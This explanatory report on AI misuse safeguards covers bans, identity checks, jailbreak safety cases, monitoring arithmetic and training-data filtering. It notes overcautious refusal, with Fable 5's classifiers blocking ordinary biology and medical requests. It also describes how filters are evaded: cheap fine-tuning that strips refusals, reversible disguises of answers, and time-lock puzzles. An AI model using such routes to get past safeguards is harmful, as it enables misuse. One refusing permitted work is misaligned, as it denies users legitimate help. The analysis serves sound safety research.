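Account bans and identity checks use information that classifiers lack, such as who the user is and what they asked last week. Anthropic says its routine is to detect and investigate suspicious activity, identify who is responsible where possible, ban the accounts, improve the safeguards, and share what it learned with governments and others.

A developer can't sensibly ban people for a single alarm. If one request in a million comes from someone planning mass harm, a classifier that flags 0.05% of traffic will flag 500 requests in that million, and at least 499 of them will come from other people. A pattern of alarms from one account is much more informative. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that temporarily suspends an account after repeated suspicious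 requests, then warns the user, then bans them. A person reviews the worst cases and may report them to the authorities.

There is some public evidence of monitoring in practice. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from cyberattacks to biological misuse. In one case, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, Anthropic banned the account of an actor linked to Iran and built new detection tools, but only after the actor had used Claude to develop recommendations for targeting US naval forces.

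The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reported that none of the cases involved Fable or Mythos-class models, except for one attempt to copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. The stronger safeguards on those models may have worked. There may also have been little time for misuse, since the public had Fable 5 for only about two months of the period, or Anthropic may have missed some cases. The company admits that sophisticated actors exploit the overlap between harmful and ordinary biology to keep what it calls "plausible deniability". A patient attacker with a believable research project may never produce a pattern that prompts an investigation.

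Monitoring also helps developers find jailbreaks to patch. The developer that Clymer and colleagues imagine pays people to report jailbreaks, buys them on black markets if an amateur could afford them, and adds every one it finds to the training data. It updates the model and classifiers every 24 hours, so a jailbreak that took weeks to find might work for only a day. This standard is ambitious, and it doesn't stop a jailbreak whose owner keeps it secret and uses it too rarely to be noticed.

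Verifying users' identities makes bans harder to evade, because a banned user can't simply open another account. It also helps with requests whose wording doesn't reveal their purpose. A hospital's security team and a criminal gang may ask for the same scan of the hospital's software. A classifier has to treat the two requests alike, but a developer that has checked who is asking can allow the security team's request and refuse the gang's.

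Anthropic has built much of its release strategy around this idea. It limits the least restricted versions of its best models to vetted customers. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three levels of access in October, and security teams can apply for the one that suits their work. The models on general sale still block most cyber work. Access can also depend on the user's field. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still in place.

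Monitoring should matter most for these customers, because they face fewer classifiers and trusted accounts can be stolen or misused. But Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the page for the newest restricted model, describes an exception. Eligible security customers who already had an agreement that the company stores none of their data are exempt from the usual 30-day retention until automated monitoring on their own infrastructure is ready. Classifiers and monitoring are both weaker for those customers, so a lot depends on the original vetting.

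### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

A skilled tester needed 30 hours to find a serious jailbreak for Anthropic's 2026 system, but red-teaming alone can't establish whether that is good enough. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its strategy paper that current methods can measure how hard a dangerous ability is to reach, but that relating those measurements to overall risk needs more research.

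Clymer and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit Redwood Research, propose a way to show that safeguards are strong enough, using an example safety case for a hypothetical assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and count only attempts that last more than two weeks.

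The developer's experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a person would need. Red-teamers then try to get the guarded assistant to fulfil them. Graders score each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). This produces a curve for each red-teamer relating hours spent evading safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled.

Banning testers would make these curves erratic, since they would spend much of their time locked out. The developer instead leaves their accounts open, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds a time penalty. A separate team works out how long the penalty should be by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks, and experts adjust it for illegal methods the team can't use.

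The developer then feeds the curves into what the researchers call an uplift model, which estimates the expected harm per year:

$$R = a\,D\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

*a* is the number of attempts per year, and *D* is the damage from a successful one. The function *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to invest, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who invests time *t*. An unguarded assistant raises *p*(*t*) because the same work takes less time. Safeguards lower it again because attackers must spend time evading them. The developer estimates *R* with the guarded assistant on the market and with no assistant, and the difference is the uplift.

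Safeguards delay an attacker much more when each request needs its own jailbreak than when one jailbreak works for all of them. Suppose a project needs 100 answers and the attacker can use five a day, so the project takes 20 days with an unguarded model. If each answer requires three extra hours of jailbreaking, that adds 300 hours, or about 37 eight-hour days, and the project takes nearly two months. Many people would give up. But if the attacker spends 30 hours finding one universal jailbreak that works for all 100 requests, the project takes only about 24 days. If someone else has already published the jailbreak, the safeguards add almost no time.

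A search time of 30 hours, or even 100, wouldn't by itself deter someone prepared to spend months on a weapon. The Anthropic figure understates the difficulty, because it describes only the one tester who succeeded. The whole group spent over 1,700 hours to find that one jailbreak, and a novice would presumably do worse. Still, the developers' case would be weak without the bans and patches that follow the discovery of a universal jailbreak.

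For that reason, the developer in Clymer and colleagues' example keeps testing after release and commits to fixing the safeguards or restricting access within a month of seeing the risk rise towards its limit. To check whether a month is fast enough, they simulated a universal jailbreak suddenly defeating all the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the limit, because attackers still needed time to finish their projects. A developer that takes a month to respond would therefore have about two months to notice the rising risk.

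The three-month margin is based on the assumption that the jailbreak doesn't change how often people attempt mass harm, but a famous jailbreak might well attract more attempts. The researchers call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They also say that their kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests can cause significant harm or when the harm happens quickly. That is a serious limit for cyberattacks, where a single answer can be enough.

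The example also covers only novices, not well-funded attackers. Anthropic cited concern about well-resourced groups as one reason it blocked so much biology on Fable 5. A developer could write a similar case for well-funded attackers, but it would need a much stronger red team and could rely much less on the time an attack takes to deter them. The exercise is still useful because the developer has to state how many attackers it expects, how long they will persist and how fast it will react, and outsiders can then challenge each number.

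### The cost to harmless users

One objection is that safeguards this strict block a lot of legitimate work. The 0.05% refusal rate may not answer this objection, because it comes from classifiers aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By the time Fable 5 came out, Anthropic was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of questions about biological weapons was enough, and it launched the model with almost all biology blocked.

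*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes users' complaints that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that sessions stopped in the middle of a task. Even after the company relaxed the rules, one observer joked that the model still wouldn't answer a basic question about human reproduction.

Anthropic relaxed the classifier on 7 August. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, with advice from internal and external experts. It then produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests were diverted to a weaker model. People asking about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork should see far fewer interruptions, and doctors and nurses can get more help with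 clinical tasks.

This answers part of the objection well, because it shows that a developer can start with crude blocks and make them more precise within two months. Anthropic says the alternative was to withhold Fable 5 from everyone for weeks or months longer, including the great majority who never ask about biology. But the company published no figure for how many harmful requests the looser classifier misses. It says only that the new version still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research content. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% came from greater accuracy and how much from accepting more risk.

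The change also did little for professional biologists, because Fable 5 still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which Anthropic considers dual-use. Better classifiers may not solve this, because harmless and harmful projects can involve the same work. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on the toxic parts of snake venom.

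Anthropic offers these users verified access. In August, it said it had enrolled the first participants in a programme, developed with the US government, to let life scientists use Mythos-class models. Researchers can now apply through a verification programme to use Mythos 5.2 with looser biology safeguards. Since the model is open only to vetted organisations, large companies and universities will probably get access more easily than a scientist working alone, who may have to use a weaker model for the same research.

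## The view that every released model should be assumed breakable

Layered safeguards work only if developers find and close jailbreaks faster than attackers can exploit them. Some researchers think nobody should rely on that when a model could help cause mass harm. In their view, whoever decides whether to release such a model should assume its safeguards have already failed.

*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at FAR.AI, states this view most plainly. It concerns models that customers can fine-tune, or train further on their own examples. The paper argues that until someone invents safeguards that survive fine-tuning, releasing such a model also releases "its evil twin", which has the same abilities and will use them for anyone. It calls for developers to show that a model could not cause severe harm even "in the likely event of total safeguard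 failure".

Others accept much of the premise but stop short of that rule. Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026) that there is "no foolproof way" to keep people from using AI models for harmful tasks. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, a commentary on the shutdown in the business newsletter Stratechery, defends Anthropic's cautious roll-out of Fable 5 but names jailbreaks as the problem with releasing such models to the public. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that "all models are fundamentally vulnerable" in principle, but that developers can make attacks much harder in practice. It wants the government's response to depend on how severe a jailbreak is.

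### Refusals undone through the developer's own service

In 2023 OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI trained a private version of the model on examples the customer uploaded, and the weights never left the company. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) found that ten examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to make the model comply with nearly any harmful instruction. Developers use thousands or even millions of examples to teach a model to refuse. Harmless training data also weakened the refusals, though less, so an honest customer could damage a model's safeguards without noticing.

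GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, was no more resistant to fine-tuning. In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned it on 340 examples, at an estimated total cost of under $245. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 94.9% of 59 test requests, compared with 6.8% for the original. It kept nearly all of its measured ability, scoring 81.3% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, against 82.0% before.

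These experiments measured how readily the models complied with prohibited requests more than how dangerous their answers were. The test requests came partly from OpenAI's general usage rules, and some were as mild as asking for an email promoting payday loans. GPT-4 also had much less knowledge that could help an attacker than today's models have. The results were alarming because a customer could undo a developer's safety training for less than the cost of a cheap laptop.

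Zhan and colleagues were working with OpenAI, which started filtering harmful training data after they reported their findings, but their own examples still got through when they wrote their paper. By 2025, developers commonly ran classifiers on a customer's data before training and rejected data with too much flagged material, according to *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025).

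Murphy and colleagues found that such screening wasn't enough. They trained models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, to stop refusing harmful requests. A training job on a closed model cost about $50 on average and took between 1.5 and 4 hours. The resulting models scored close to the maximum on a standard test of how specific and convincing their harmful answers were. Most of the OpenAI models tested also kept their general knowledge, and in several cases newer models were more vulnerable than older ones. However, Google's service had no screening to defeat, and Claude 3 Haiku was a small, old model, so we can learn little from the experiment about Anthropic's best models.

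OpenAI has since been closing this route. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the option on 7 May 2026, and the remaining customers can't start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. The page gives no safety reason, and the decision may have been purely commercial. The evil-twin argument covers only models that customers can fine-tune. To extend it to every released model, its supporters need to show that ordinary prompts will also get past the safeguards.

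*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reported that many published defences against adversarial prompts failed once attackers adapted their methods to them, which gives some support to the view that every released model should be assumed breakable.

### What the proofs establish

A poor record might only mean that nobody has found the right defence yet. Several groups of theorists have tried to prove that no defence can fully solve the problem. Their theorems do limit what a developer can promise, but each depends on assumptions that matter a lot here, and none shows how much time or money an attack would take.

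Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied behaviours that training makes rare but doesn't remove. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

$$\mathbb{P} = \alpha\,\mathbb{P}_{-} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_{+}$$

Here $\mathbb{P}$ is the model's probability distribution over text, $\mathbb{P}_{-}$ is the badly behaved part, and $\alpha$ is its weight before anyone types a prompt. Safety fine-tuning makes $\alpha$ tiny. But a prompt changes the weights, because the model adjusts to the kind of text it is continuing. Each sentence that fits the bad part better than the good part shifts some weight towards the bad part. Wolf and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is above zero, some prompt will make the whole model behave almost as badly as its bad part. The prompt needs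 about this many sentences:

$$n = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

$\beta$ measures how easy the two parts are to tell apart, and $\epsilon$ is how far the model's behaviour may still be from that of the bad part. The logarithm is a problem for developers because making a behaviour much rarer lengthens the required prompt only slightly. Wolf and colleagues estimated $\beta$ at between 5 and 20 for some of Meta's Llama models. With $\beta$ at 5, making a behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only about 1.4 sentences to the required prompt.

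The proof assumes that the model divides into these two parts, that they stay distinguishable, and that the bad part behaves badly whatever the prompt. Nobody can extract such a part from a real model, so in experiments with Llama 2, Wolf and colleagues used a second copy that they had trained to behave badly. They studied traits such as disagreeableness, and the model's behaviour changed after roughly three sentences, as the theory predicted. But being disagreeable is different from giving correct instructions for a weapon, and the theorem covers only whether the text shows bad behaviour, not whether the advice in it works.

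The theorem also covers only the model itself, not the classifiers and account bans a developer can add. It guarantees that a prompt exists but puts no limit on how long an outsider would take to find it against those defences. Wolf and colleagues see a "silver lining" in their result that a better-trained model needs a longer prompt, since a developer could limit prompt length. They also found hints that safety training lowers $\alpha$ while raising $\beta$, which would make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out, though they leave this as a conjecture.

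Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that classifiers, which judge text from outside the model, have limits too. One of their arguments uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result implying that no single procedure can tell, for every possible computer program, whether it will do something forbidden. So no classifier can perfectly sort harmful code from harmless code. They acknowledge that, strictly, the theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. Virus scanners are still useful despite facing the same limit.

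Their other main proof does apply to text of limited length. Suppose a model can disguise its answer in any reversible way the user asks for, the user can undo the disguise, and the filter checks only the answer. Any harmless-looking answer could then be a forbidden one in disguise, so the filter would have to block every answer to guarantee that no forbidden one gets through.

Glukhov and colleagues say that this strict result, which assumes the filter sees only the answer, doesn't hold for systems that look at the request and the answer together, and that they didn't consider methods that read a model's internal activity. Anthropic's 2026 classifiers look at the request and answer together and also read internal activity. The undecidability result still applies to them, and users can still assemble a forbidden answer from permitted pieces. But those users must know how the pieces fit together,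 and someone who knows that needs less help from the model. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating misuse as a security problem and managing it with access controls and monitoring, which is close to what developers now do. They don't conclude that developers should withhold models.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) addresses a weakness of nearly every commercial filter. A filter has to use much less computation than the model it guards, because checking every request would otherwise be too expensive. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are messages that can be sealed quickly but take a long computation to open. The paper describes a model that has time to open such a puzzle and follow the harmful request inside. A much faster filter doesn't have time, so it can't distinguish the sealed request from an innocent prompt.

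The result assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers generally believe but haven't proved. It also shows only that some models defeat every fast filter. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may be contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses tend to turn up in practice. Their example is a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network that had looked like a theoretical curiosity until a thief used it in 2016 to take more than $60 million. That's a fair reason to take the result seriously, but it isn't evidence that Fable 5.2 or Astra has such a weakness, or that an attacker could find it easily.

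The paper concludes that no filter outside the model can make the model safe, a stronger claim than its proof about prompts supports. This conclusion doesn't rule out the probes in Anthropic's newest system, which work from inside the model. The main theorem also doesn't cover a slow review of old conversations that uses as much computing power as the model itself. Such a review would come too late to block the answer but might still identify the attacker.

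### A thousand tries

The case against relying on safeguards is easier to see with some arithmetic. Suppose a service blocks 99.9% of harmful attempts. If each attempt gets through with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a safeguard blocks 99.9% of jailbreak attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%. Over 3,000 attempts, the chance is about 95%. Blocking 99.99% would reduce the chance over 1,000 attempts to about 10%, but an attacker who can automate the work could make 10,000 attempts and raise it back to about 63%.

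The 63% depends heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent, and real attempts aren't. The table keeps the same starting block rate and changes one assumption at a time. Its figures are illustrative, not measured.

| Assumption | Chance of at least one success in up to 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every attempt is independent | 63% |
| One attacker in ten has an approach that works 1% of the time, and the rest have none that works | 10% |
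| The attacker learns from failures, and the success rate rises to 0.5% after 500 attempts | 95% |
| Each failure carries a 1% risk of a permanent ban | 9% |
| Each failure carries a 5% risk of a permanent ban | 2% |

Persistence gains attackers little if most of them are repeating an idea that will never work. But if they learn from each failure, the simple calculation underestimates their chance of success. Published block rates usually don't show which is closer to the truth, because they average over many attackers and requests.

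Bans make the largest difference, provided they last. If each failed attempt carries a 5% risk of a ban, an attacker gets about 20 attempts per account and would need around 50 accounts to expect one success. Creating those accounts might take an afternoon if each requires only a free email address, but passport checks would make it seriously difficult. Bans are also less effective against many separate attackers. If 50 attackers each have a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%, the same figure the calculation started with. If a successful attacker publishes the method, the others can use it too.

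A single successful jailbreak may not be enough to do harm, however, and the more answers an attacker needs, the more chances the defender has to catch them. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* assumes that someone needs 100 answers to make a biological weapon, and that monitoring has only a 5% chance of catching each request. The chance of catching this person before the last answer is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or 99.4%. Fairly poor monitoring would be enough, as long as getting caught leads to a ban and a call to the police.

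Redwood raises the obvious objection that more than 200 people might try. At these rates, the chance that at least one of 200 would finish is about 70%. Redwood's answer is to shut the service down or strengthen the monitoring considerably once more than three FBI investigations are open. This answer is better than it may look, because the developer would catch well over a hundred attackers for each one who got through and so would probably have plenty of warning.

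But the 99.4% figure assumes that each request is independent, as the attacker's 63% did. A disguise that fools the monitors on the first request will probably fool them on the next 99 as well. If one attacker in five had such a disguise, the developer could never catch more than 80% of attackers, however many requests they made. Redwood hopes to avoid this by combining many different monitors, so that no single disguise fools them all.

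The number of answers an attacker needs matters even more. The same monitoring catches an attacker who needs ten answers only 40% of the time, and one who needs a single answer 5% of the time. Redwood thought that cybercrime would require even more requests than a biological weapon, because models that weren't "massively superhuman" would mainly save criminals labour. That assumption looks less safe now that a model can find unknown flaws in well-tested software. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the post, *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, accepted layered defences for the near term but asked what developers would do once models surpassed human experts in fields related to weapons or cybercrime, which is now a practical question for software attacks.

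### Judging a release by the unguarded model

A developer that can't rule out a jailbreak can still estimate how much harm one could do. It would train a version of the model that answers every request, then have experts measure how much this version helps an attacker. If it helps only a little, a jailbreak would do little harm and the developer can release the model. If it could help cause mass harm, the developer would withhold the model or give it only to a small group of vetted users.

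The testing half of this proposal is not very controversial. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by FAR.AI, argues that companies should report results both with and without safeguards. Tests without safeguards show what companies and regulators should prepare for if someone finds a jailbreak or steals the weights, and tests with them show whether the safeguards work. The dispute is about which result should decide whether a model is released. Clymer and colleagues distinguish a safety case based on a model's inability to cause harm from one based on its safeguards. Anyone who assumes that safeguards will fail can accept only a case based on inability.

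There are good reasons to base release decisions on what a model can do without its safeguards. A finding that the unguarded model lacks an ability is provisional, but a new jailbreak can't overturn it overnight, as it can a claim about safeguards. The decision would also no longer depend on guesses about how many attackers there are or how long they will persist, which developers have a commercial interest in keeping low. And some harms can't be undone by fixing the jailbreak afterwards, such as the release of a pathogen or the disclosure of a flaw in a power grid's software.

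This rule would probably have kept GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5 off general sale in 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic both relied on safeguards to justify releasing their models to the public.

Restricting a model to vetted users is also a safeguard that can fail, so supporters of the rule have to explain why they trust vetting more than classifiers. Their best answer is probably that vetting reduces the number of people who can try to break the model. If each attacker independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64% with fifty attackers and about 4% with two.

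The main objection is that the rule treats a difficult bypass as if it were easy. Suppose an unguarded model would add ten percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack, and that safeguards stop 19 of every 20 attacks it would have made possible. The increase is then about half a percentage point. Someone might well find that unacceptable, but a rule that assumes failure would treat it the same as a ten-point increase. Developers would also have less reason to build better safeguards, because the rule gives them no credit for doing so. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, gives evidence of progress. The time his team needed to break a model rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart, although the team still broke both.

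Withholding a model also does harm, much of it to defenders. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called the June shutdown reckless and pointed out that Chinese developers released two strong open-weight models, Kimi K2.7-Code and GLM-5.2, at around the same time. It conceded that this didn't prove they matched Mythos. It argued that an export control can gain time, "but friction is not safety". The same applies to withholding a model if competitors are only a few months behind, as Schneier assumes. But if a few months' delay is worth having when a government imposes it, the delay that classifiers impose on attackers is worth something too.

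It is most reasonable to assume that a model will be jailbroken when a few answers could cause great harm and no other available model could supply them. Attacks on well-defended software fit that description better than biological weapons development, which takes many steps and gives monitors many chances to detect misuse. But withholding the best models also does the most damage in software security, because defenders need the same capabilities to find flaws before attackers do.

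## The view that dangerous knowledge should be kept out of the model

A jailbreak changes which requests a model answers, but it can't produce knowledge that the model never acquired. Someone who expects every safeguard to fail can therefore still support releasing a model that lacks dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI of its study with the UK AI Security Institute, says that even a "fully jailbroken model is unlikely to be helpful" if it is ignorant of the dangerous subject.

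If a model lacked dangerous knowledge, its developer wouldn't have to find each jailbreak before an attacker used it, and a thief who stole the weights would get little of that knowledge from them. Removing the knowledge would also help with open-weight models, which classifiers and account bans can't protect. Removal also seems like something a regulator could require, because an inspector could examine the model once instead of trusting the developer to keep patching it.

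Researchers have had some success keeping dangerous knowledge out of small models, mostly in subjects that are fairly easy to separate from the rest of science. It is much less clear that anyone could do the same for the cyber abilities that caused the trouble over Fable 5.

### Filtering the training data

The simplest way to keep knowledge out of a model is to remove the documents that contain it before the main training. The most thorough public test of this is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which EleutherAI has summarized. The researchers wanted a model without knowledge useful for biological weapons, and they measured success with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless facts about viruses and laboratory methods.

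Their filter had four steps:

1. A language model read about 24,000 documents on the unwanted subjects and listed their key terms.
2. A program searched the training data for those terms. About 92% of documents contained too few of them to matter and went straight through.
3. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, scored how likely each remaining document was to contain the unwanted knowledge.
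4. The researchers discarded documents that scored above a threshold, and repeated a little of the remaining text so that filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same amount.

Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. For most of the training text, they skipped the classifier and discarded everything the keyword search caught, about 8% of documents.

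They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) from scratch. The filtered models did no better than guessing when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the alternatives. The researchers saw no loss on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense.

Next they simulated an attacker who has the weights by training the models on the kind of biology text they had filtered out. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as the best post-training safeguards they tried.

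*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing for this much retraining would still cost under $100 for an attacker who already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be harder to obtain than the computing, since the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce.

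Filtering is easier to undo when the removed data is freely available, as it sometimes is. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. The researchers then restored the lost performance with about $80 of computing time, using the sequences they had held back, most of which anyone can download.

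Users of a closed model can't retrain it unless the developer sells fine-tuning or someone steals the weights, so retraining is a harsher test than most people attacking Fable 5.2 or Astra could apply. It is still a good way to find out whether knowledge is really missing.

Anthropic tried filtering on its own training data in 2025, with smaller effects. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on harmful multiple-choice questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's margin over guessing:

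$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25}=\frac{2.9}{8.7}\approx 33\%$$

Harmless abilities didn't fall significantly. But the unfiltered model had little of the relevant knowledge to remove, and the researchers left retraining for later work. Choosing what to remove was also difficult. A classifier based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at sorting artificial test documents, but adding it as a second check on the real data made the filter worse.

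Developers rarely publish details of how they filter training data. OpenAI has said that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the data for an open-weight model it released in 2025. EleutherAI noted at the time that no developer had described its filtering method, how much data it removed or what effect this had. EleutherAI's Stella Biderman told Fortune (2025) that companies "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it". She attributed the secrecy to competition and worries about copyright.

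### Smaller filters and removable compartments

Filtering whole documents discards a lot of harmless text and can still miss a dangerous paragraph in an ordinary article. Models can learn from even short passages. OpenAI's early model GPT-2 was trained on English web pages and picked up basic French from the occasional French phrases in them. Rathi and Radford (2026) use this example in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* to argue for filtering individual tokens.

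The researchers chose to remove medical knowledge because their models were too small to have any dangerous ability worth measuring. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and the researchers either stopped the model from learning to predict them or replaced them with a placeholder. With placeholders, their largest model, at 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they filtered out whole documents instead, the equivalent was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on medical exams and lost little ability in other subjects.

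A model that knows nothing about a subject might fail to recognise questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, and was not noticeably more likely to refuse other questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

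In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used some of the discarded documents to train the model to get worse at predicting medical text, at regular intervals during the main training. At about one billion parameters, an attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to bring the model up to an unfiltered model's level, 20 times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. That is still only as much text as a few hundred research papers would probably contain.

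All these methods leave the developer with a single model that lacks sensitive knowledge a vaccine laboratory may need. Training a second leading model for the laboratory would be extremely expensive. Several groups have therefore tried to confine the sensitive knowledge to one part of a model, so that the developer can delete that part from the public version.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, with a small part of the model reserved for biology. Biology articles changed only the reserved part. For some of the other articles, they switched that part off so that the rest of the model learned to work without it. The remaining articles trained the whole model normally. After training, they set the reserved part to zero. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6%.

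This method copes with labelling mistakes better than filtering does. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on stories in English and Spanish, and deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. The part of the model that remained after the removal had learned only as much Spanish from those 144 million unlabelled tokens as a model would normally learn from 965,000. Once one part of the model specialises in Spanish, most further learning from Spanish text seems to happen there, even when the text is unlabelled.

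In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once with a method called GRAM. They gave an 800-million-parameter model separate compartments for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Each compartment could be on or off, so one training run produced 16 possible configurations. Deleting a compartment worked nearly as well as never training on its subject, and the method remained comparable to filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) divided knowledge much more finely, making each of about six million Wikipedia articles separately removable.

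### Why unlearning often only hides knowledge

Filtering and compartments have to be in place before training, so they can't help with models that already exist. Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge after training. *ConceptGuard* (2026) describes the usual procedure: a developer collects a "forget set" of material to remove and a "retain set" of material to preserve, then adjusts the weights to erase the influence of the forget set without harming performance on the retain set. One common method, RMU, pushes the model's internal activity towards random values when it processes forbidden text.

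After unlearning, a model may fail ordinary tests on a subject it still knows. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, a model that had unlearned biology with RMU regained its old level in 50 training steps, while a model trained without articles on biology and related subjects needed 350. The first model probably relearned biology so much faster because it hadn't lost the knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues have even better evidence. They retrained models on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to the biology in question. This quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful material, but the filtered models regained nothing. The text could hardly have taught the missing biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights of the circuit-broken models.

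Roland and colleagues saw a similar failure with another unlearning method and concluded that the method suppresses knowledge without removing it. O'Brien and colleagues quote an earlier finding that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leaves the abilities themselves unchanged, which may explain the failure.

Deeper unlearning tends to damage a model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that standard methods struggle to suppress hazardous answers without harming closely related harmless expertise, because the two share internal representations. A developer therefore has to choose between a shallower edit that someone can reverse and a deeper one that makes the product worse.

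### Biology and software flaws

Filtering training data works best on a subject with its own literature. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it can remove precise scientific facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests, which a model can learn from almost anywhere in its training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) makes a similar distinction, and adds that filtering out a whole scientific field seems to have a more lasting effect than filtering out a niche topic.

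Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology fits that description fairly well, since a programmer or a history student can do without advanced virology. But the wider cuts, which last longest, also remove more of what biologists and doctors need. When Glarou and Jaggi suppressed medicine in their largest model, its performance on harmless biology questions also fell, by about a seventh as much as its performance on medicine, on their measure.

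Keeping dangerous biological knowledge out of a model has a large potential benefit. Dario Amodei, writing for Anthropic in July 2026, worried that a capable model might help someone weaponise a pandemic virus quickly, while defending against it would take years. If he is right, removal may prevent the most harm in biology, which is also the field where it is most practical.

Finding software flaws is close to ordinary programming. Someone looking for a flaw reads the code, works out what it will do with unexpected input and compares that with what its author intended, as programmers do whenever they debug. Amazon's tests of Fable 5 showed how hard the two are to separate. The model repaired code it refused to review, and repairing a flaw generally means finding it first.

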